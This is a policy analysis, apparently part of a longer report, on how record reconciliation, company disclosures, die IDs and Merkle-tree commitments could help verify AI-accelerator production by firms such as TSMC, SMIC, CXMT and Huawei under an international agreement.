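No publicly known chemical weapons program was discovered through a mismatch between an importer's and an exporter's figures. Other evidence exposed the best-known omissions. In 2011, Libya's new government declared weapons that the Gaddafi government had hidden. In Syria, OPCW experts found gaps in the government's declaration partly by analyzing chemical samples and interviewing officials. Comparing the figures may still deter cheating or prompt useful questions, but those benefits are hard to measure.

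### What oil and mining companies say they paid

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) compares payments from oil, gas and mining companies with the amounts that governments say they received. In a traditional EITI report, an independent administrator collects both sets of figures, lists the differences and asks each side for receipts. Member countries must explain any differences that remain.

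The first comparison often produces large differences, but most disappear once the administrator sees the receipts. A company may have reported a tax when it became due, while the government reported it when the money arrived. An official may have recorded a payment under the wrong subsidiary or the wrong tax. After these corrections, the remaining difference is commonly at most a percent or two of total payments. The EITI has since allowed some countries to regularly publish government data instead of doing a full reconciliation, partly because reconciliation takes a lot of work and often finds little.

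Reconciliation has also uncovered a serious problem in Nigeria. Nigeria LNG, a natural gas exporter, paid billions of dollars in dividends to the state oil company over several years. Nigeria's EITI auditors found that the state oil company had received the money but hadn't passed it on to the account shared by the country's federal, state and local governments. The two companies' accounts of the payments matched, so the mismatch appeared only when the auditors checked whether the money had reached the shared account.

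The mismatch over the Sophgo dies also arose one step after the first transaction. The Nigerian auditors could demand records of the later step, but readers of TSMC's accounts couldn't.

### Two countries' records of the same trade

National trade statistics provide the largest set of paired reports. One country's exports to another should equal the second country's imports from the first, but they rarely do. In 2006, the United States recorded $287.8 billion of imports from China, while China recorded $203.5 billion of exports to the United States, 29 percent less. A joint study by the two governments attributed much of the gap to goods that passed through third places such as Hong Kong, where traders often raised the price before sending them on.

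Smaller differences arise because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporters don't. The International Monetary Fund long assumed that this adds 10 percent, then lowered the figure to 6 percent. For the $6.45 billion of GPUs that went to Malaysia in early 2025, the choice between those two rates changes the expected import value by about $260 million, enough to buy more than 7,000 accelerators. Shipping such light and valuable goods probably adds much less than either rate.

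South African gold shows how badly an accuser can misread such gaps. In 2016, the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD published a study that reported $78 billion of gold missing from South Africa's export records between 2000 and 2014. South Africa had recorded most of the exports, but it published much of that gold only as a total, without naming destination countries. The study compared individual countries' records, so it missed that gold. Comparing world totals would have revealed the mistake, and UNCTAD later revised the study.

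Economists have found tax evasion by comparing gaps in trade data across many products. Fisman and Wei's "Tax Rates and Tax Evasion" (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. The gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes, growing by about 3 percent for each additional percentage point of tax. Discrepancies caused by freight costs and late shipments wouldn't normally rise with tax rates, so the pattern is strong evidence that importers were underreporting or mislabeling goods.

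There was also a plausible motive for a later reversal in the gap between American and Chinese trade figures. After the United States raised tariffs in 2018, its recorded imports from China fell much more than China's recorded exports to the United States. Federal Reserve economists Hunter Clark and Anna Wong concluded in 2021 that tariff evasion by American importers explained much of the change.

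A chip verifier could use the same approach. If mismatches grew only for accelerators that an agreement restricted, or only after the restrictions began, honest timing errors would be a less likely explanation. But Fisman and Wei could compare thousands of products, each with its own tax rate, while the accelerator market has a few dozen products, and vendors don't publish separate sales figures for most of them.

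## Hidden production that leaves the public numbers in balance, and the records that would reveal it

Fisman and Wei could measure tax evasion because Chinese importers had no control over Hong Kong's export records. A chipmaker hiding production may not face such an independent record. Comparing accounts only detects disagreements between them, so it will find nothing if the chipmaker can adjust every figure that would contradict a false one, or if its trading partners publish nothing.

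### Why some false accounts still balance

Engineers reconcile meter readings using a matrix of balance equations, and the same matrix can be used to identify which false figures would go undetected. If *A* is this matrix and *m* is the list of true figures, *Am* is the imbalance. A company that adds errors *e* to its figures changes the imbalance to *Am* + *Ae*. Whenever *Ae* = 0, the imbalance stays the same, so no test based on these equations can detect the errors, however large they are.

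The stock equation, *S*₀ + *P* = *D* + *W* + *S*₁, can balance even when a vendor hides chips. A vendor that made and shipped 1,100 accelerators can report 1,000 for both production and shipments, or report 1,100 produced, 1,000 shipped and 100 scrapped. Because the equation has five figures, they can be wrong in four independent ways and still balance. The accounts of suppliers and customers add more equations, but these constrain the vendor only if somebody else controls the figures in them.

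| How the accelerators stay hidden | What the accounts contain | Why they balance |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as another product | Accelerator dies sold as phone processors | Wafers, revenue and purchases all match |
| Recorded as scrap | Good dies or packages listed as failures | False scrap fills the gap in output |
| Sold to a private buyer | A true sale | The buyer publishes nothing to compare |
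| Omitted by the whole chain | Nothing | Every seller and buyer leaves out the same goods |

The public numbers can balance without any false entry if a vendor sells to an undeclared buyer or a producer publishes nothing. But a vendor that makes more than it declares has to relabel the extra output, falsely record it as scrapped, or get its suppliers to lie too.

Relabeling is easiest when one factory makes both products for the same customer. SMIC makes both phone processors and Ascend dies for Huawei, and Tom's Hardware reports that phone chips and accelerators need the same family of process nodes. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Five percent of that is 36,000 wafers a year. About 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910C's fit on a wafer, so at a 35 percent yield these wafers would produce about a million working dies, enough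 for 500,000 accelerators at two each. If SMIC and Huawei both recorded the dies as phone processors, the counterparty equation would still hold.

This hypothetical case is a problem for treaties that treat AI chips differently from other chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor AI chips from fabrication onward but leave sales of other advanced chips unrestricted. A false label could therefore exempt a wafer from monitoring unless inspectors at the plant checked which design was on it.

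False scrap is harder to spot when true yields are low. Understating the yield by five percentage points hides 6 percent of a foundry's good dies if the true yield is 85 percent, but 14 percent if it is 35 percent. In the SMIC example, 14 percent would be 144,000 dies, enough for 72,000 accelerators. Those dies would still need memory, so an HBM count might expose them, but China's HBM yields are low too. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only about a quarter of the HBM made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, works. If CXMT reported a yield of 20 percent instead of 25, it would hide a fifth of its usable output.

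A government with authority over the whole supply chain can order every company in it to omit the same goods. A verifier could then try to check the suppliers of gases and other inputs, but these may not be independent either. According to Wang and colleagues, state investment vehicles together hold more than 30 percent of CXMT. A gas plant on CXMT's site supplies most of its gas. Xinfeng, a neighboring packaging and testing firm, gets over 99 percent of its revenue from CXMT, so it would be unlikely to contradict CXMT's account.

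### What China's chip companies publish

SMIC is listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong and reports every quarter. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion and sales of 3.03 million wafers, counted as 8-inch equivalents. The 36,000 wafers in the example are 12-inch and count as 2.25 each, so one quarter's share of them would be 0.7 percent of the wafers SMIC sold that quarter.

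SMIC divides its wafer revenue among five uses:

| Use | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 40.6% |
| Industrial and automotive | 19.3% |
| Computers and tablets | 18.3% |
| Smartphones | 14.3% |
| Connected and wearable devices | 7.5% |

None of these categories is for data centers, so wafer revenue from Ascend dies must be in one of them, and outsiders can't tell which. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected. But the examples reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, not accelerators.

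According to DIGITIMES, SMIC stopped disclosing the revenue share of FinFET, the transistor design it uses for its most advanced chips, in the second quarter of 2020, and stopped breaking down revenue by process node in the first quarter of 2022. Shilov notes in *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* that the company had combined 14-nanometer revenue with 28-nanometer revenue, apparently because 14-nanometer volumes were so small. Epoch AI's method for TSMC starts from revenue by node, so it can't be used for SMIC.

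A company's total profit depends on too many things to be a useful measure of one product's yield, though some outsiders have tried to infer SMIC's advanced production from its profits. SMIC's revenue rose 27 percent in 2024 while its net profit fell 45 percent. TrendForce (2025) reports a suggestion that expensive 7-nanometer production for Huawei was responsible, but attributes the fall mainly to lower investment and financial gains. When SMIC's gross margin dropped from 22.0 to 19.2 percent at the end of 2025, SMIC blamed depreciation and the news site Sina blamed low 7-nanometer yields, according to TrendForce.

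Ownership rules also affect which factories appear in the accounts. CXMT owns less than a third of two major manufacturing subsidiaries but controls most of the votes, so it reports all of their revenue as its own. SMIC put $1.31 billion into associates in the third quarter of 2026 without naming them. For an associate, a company reports only its share of the profit or loss, so any wafers an associate made would be missing from SMIC's wafer count. Some of SMIC's associates are investment funds, and no evidence connects the money to hidden production, but a verifier would need to ask where the money went.

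CXMT became easier to study when it applied to list its shares in Shanghai in December 2025. 王 (2026), in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*, reports revenue of 50.8 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026, about eight times as much as a year earlier. Most of the growth from the previous quarter came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues estimate that shipments rose 11 percent and the average price about 57 percent.

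CXMT's filings contain very little about HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, the prospectus doesn't mention it, and about 99 percent of the company's 2025 revenue came from DDR and LPDDR, the memory used in ordinary computers, servers and phones. The other 1 percent was about $86 million. If all of that came from HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, CXMT would have sold enough for 45,000 Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses.

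CXMT's auditors found its accounts for 2023 to 2025 fair "in all material respects". Auditors often treat errors below roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of revenue as immaterial, and CXMT's entire HBM business could have been close to that limit. CXMT's draft prospectus includes a standard warning that neither the securities regulator nor the exchange guarantees that the contents are true, accurate or complete.

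The exchange could require CXMT to answer questions about its customers and revenue, a power that a verifier would want. CXMT's written replies devote a chapter to those questions. Huawei isn't listed and has never had to answer such questions. It publishes an annual report, but investors can't use it to match Huawei's purchases with SMIC's sales.

| Link in the chain | What the seller publishes | What the buyer publishes |
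|---|---|---|
| SMIC to Huawei | Revenue by use, region and wafer size | No purchases by supplier |
| CXMT to Huawei | DRAM revenue, with almost nothing on HBM | No purchases by supplier |
| Huawei's own fabs to Huawei | Nothing | Nothing |
| Huawei to cloud companies | No Ascend unit sales | Total capex at listed companies such as Tencent; no comparable accounts from ByteDance |

Even ordinary memory sales to cloud companies are hard to trace to a customer. Liu (2026), in *Can China’s memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving after IPO*, relies on an unnamed source to report that Tencent and ByteDance were ordering CXMT's server memory.

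Huawei's own fabs could become the largest gap. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates several, and cite reports that their combined output could exceed SMIC's. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024. Some of the sellers are listed foreign companies, whose reported revenue from China provides some evidence of this expansion. However, equipment sales indicate a country's possible chip output and don't measure what its fabs have made.

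### What estimates of Ascend output rest on

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it at 805,000 accelerators and reject a reported figure of 200,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, but this only weakly supports SemiAnalysis's estimate, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for China's HBM stockpile.

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million accelerators by adding up four sources of memory:

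| Accelerator | Source of memory | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably LPDDR from CXMT | 750,000 | Press report of Huawei's plans |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | Estimated exports and use; distributors' revenue |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker | 240,000 | Estimated wafer capacity and yields |
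| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Distributors' revenue |

Half of these accelerators contain no HBM, so the HBM comparison that works well for Nvidia would not detect them. At 128 gigabytes each, the 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes of memory. At $15 per gigabyte, that would cost $1.4 billion, less than 3 percent of the $50 billion or more that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to earn in 2026. CXMT could correctly record all of this memory as LPDDR, the same category as memory for phones.

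The stockpile estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much of the HBM Huawei received. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory used to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for a packaging yield of 80 percent. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It would be enough for only 150,000 if Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks, and for 410,000 if it received 90 percent.

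Epoch AI estimates smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, the two firms that allegedly sent Samsung's memory to China. It treats revenue above a normal baseline as smuggling, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80 percent to Huawei. An error of $100 million in the baseline would change the result by about 33,000 910Cs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and recommends treating it as a scenario, which seems right, since the extra revenue could also have come from a few good months of legal sales.

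Other reports leave the total uncertain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* cites unnamed sources for a plan to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 of these accelerators because each has two processor dies. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue. If it sold 1.5 million accelerators, that would be $8,000 each, compared with the roughly $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Cheaper models or accelerators that Huawei keeps for its own cloud business could explain the difference, but so could a production estimate that is too high.

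Timing adds more uncertainty at SMIC than at TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. If output grows steadily from 800,000 accelerators one year to 1.5 million the next, wafer starts run 52 percent ahead of finished accelerators with an eight-month lag, but only 17 percent ahead with a three-month lag. A verifier could mistake the larger gap for diversion, and a company that was diverting chips could blame the gap on the lag.

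### Records that would reduce the slack

Unit counts would help most, because verifiers would no longer need to estimate prices and could count accelerators as nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. An outsider who divides revenue by a price that is 5 percent wrong would miscount them by nearly 300,000. If Nvidia reported the number itself with an error of 0.1 percent, the miscount would be 5,900. The counts would have to give the model and memory of each accelerator and use the same definition of a unit, because companies sometimes count each die as a GPU. They would still be the company's own figures, so they would reduce honest errors but would not expose a lie.

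Customer-level invoices would let a verifier check those counts against the other company's records. The buyer and seller would each submit a list of deliveries with the invoice number, product, quantity, and dates of shipment and receipt. Suppose a memory maker lists 500 deliveries and the vendor lists 492. Five of the missing eight arrive the following week, and two have mistyped invoice numbers. That leaves the verifier one delivery to investigate instead of a percentage gap in a year's revenue. Timing, freight and exchange rates no longer matter much because the verifier can identify each delivery. But matching can't detect a sale that both companies omit or falsely describe as phone processors.

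Auditors also check figures by asking the counterparty directly. In a positive confirmation, the auditor asks a customer or supplier to reply whether or not it agrees with a stated figure. In a blank confirmation, the counterparty fills in the figure itself, so it cannot simply approve the one it is shown. Auditing standards require the auditor to control both the request and the reply, because the audited company could otherwise forge the reply. Parmalat, an Italian food company, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said a document showing nearly €4 billion in a subsidiary's account was false. Parmalat's auditors had relied on a forged confirmation.

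To find undeclared production, a verifier has to start from records other than the vendor's, for example by taking every HBM delivery in the memory makers' records and asking the vendor to show what happened to it. The usual audit check picks sales from the company's own books and asks the customers to confirm them, which can expose invented sales but not sales left out of the books. Starting from suppliers' records is a strong test if the suppliers are honest. If they belong to a supply chain under one government, their confirmations are little better evidence than the vendor's own statement.

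Wafer-lot and die records are the most detailed and the most sensitive. A foundry processes wafers in batches called lots and tests whether each die works. With these records, an inspector could follow a lot from the first processing step to a warehouse, a customer or the scrap bin. A vendor that reported 100 good packages as failures would have to list the identifiers of the dies inside them. If an inspector later found one of those dies running in a data center, that would prove the report false. Lot records would also help detect relabeling, because an inspector could compare the product name with the masks that the foundry used to print the circuits.

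### A fingerprint of TSMC's production record

The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC should protect its die records now, before a dispute gives anyone a reason to change them. The argument depends on the Electronic Chip ID (ECID), an identifier that foundries burn into a die's fuses during testing. It typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone could spoil an ID by blowing more fuses, but couldn't restore a blown fuse or easily choose a new ID.

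TSMC hasn't confirmed that it keeps a complete archive of these IDs. nacicankaya infers from industry practice that it does, and the inference is plausible because a foundry needs such records to trace faults.

The proposal uses a Merkle tree. A hash function turns each record into a short string of characters, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different hash. TSMC would combine these hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single root hash was left. It would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, and keep the IDs private. If somebody later deleted or changed a record, the recalculated root would not match the published one.

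TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was in the record without showing the rest. For 10 million chips, it would need to supply about 24 hashes along the path from that chip to the root. Since chip IDs follow a predictable pattern, TSMC would have to add a random value to each chip's entry before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess neighboring IDs and check them against the hashes in the proof.

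A published root is a good defense against later tampering with production records, and it would cost very little. nacicankaya points out that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 for allegedly stealing TSMC's process secrets, and that an insider with similar access might alter production records to help smugglers. A published root would expose the alteration even if a state supported the insider.

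A commitment doesn't prove that the record was complete when TSMC committed to it. If TSMC produced 1.1 million accelerator dies and entered only 1 million, the root hash would still be valid. It would also be valid if TSMC entered every die but gave the wrong product or customer. A truthful record would have listed Sophgo as the customer for the dies that reached Huawei through it. That record could have helped investigators trace the dies after the teardown, but it wouldn't have alerted anyone to the diversion.

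nacicankaya considers a fraudulent original record a "somewhat contrived" threat, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them, and pressure TSMC without any outsider noticing. That is a reasonable argument for the millions of chips made before an agreement was in prospect. It is much weaker for later production. Once governments know that inspectors will use the record, a cheat has every reason to leave chips out from the start.

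An inspector can partly test whether the record is complete by reading IDs from chips in the field and asking TSMC to prove that each one is in it. If 100,000 of 1.1 million dies were missing from the record and the inspector could sample all the chips at random, reading 32 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing die. But a secret program would keep its chips away from inspectors, so reading every chip in every declared data center would find nothing wrong. The test is more useful for seized or resold accelerators, which may come from places the cheat no longer controls.

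### Whether to rely on companies' records

Companies keep detailed records because they need them to find defects, collect payments and calculate taxes. A company hiding production would have to keep false versions of all these records while still using the true ones to run the factory, and doing both would take many people. If each of 200 employees who knew about the fraud had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one did. A government that threatened them all could bring that chance close to zero. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

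Companies' main objection is trade secrecy. Invoices show what each customer pays, and die records show a foundry's yields and how many chips each customer plans to sell. Competitors and their governments would value this information highly. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading records on site and taking away only the totals and the unmatched deliveries. The Merkle tree would also help, since TSMC could commit to its records years before showing them to anyone. Some leakage would still be likely if many inspectors needed access, so a verifier has reason to start with unit counts and ask for invoices and lot records only when the counts don't match.

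State pressure is harder to deal with than commercial secrecy, because an inspector can promise to keep a company's secrets but can't protect it from a government that orders it to lie. Each side in an agreement would probably distrust records from companies under the other's control. If SMIC published a fingerprint of its records, that would show only that nobody had changed them since. The verifier would need some measurements that the company didn't produce, such as the verifier's own count of wafers entering and leaving a plant.

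*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes the stricter solution of tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and stopping production at any fab that inspectors couldn't track. A government could then no longer gain time by refusing access or handing over incomplete records. The paper also argues that covert fabs can't produce frontier AI chips today. Even if that is right, a known fab could still make accelerators secretly and ship them under another product's name. To prevent that, the government would have to allow inspectors inside the plant.
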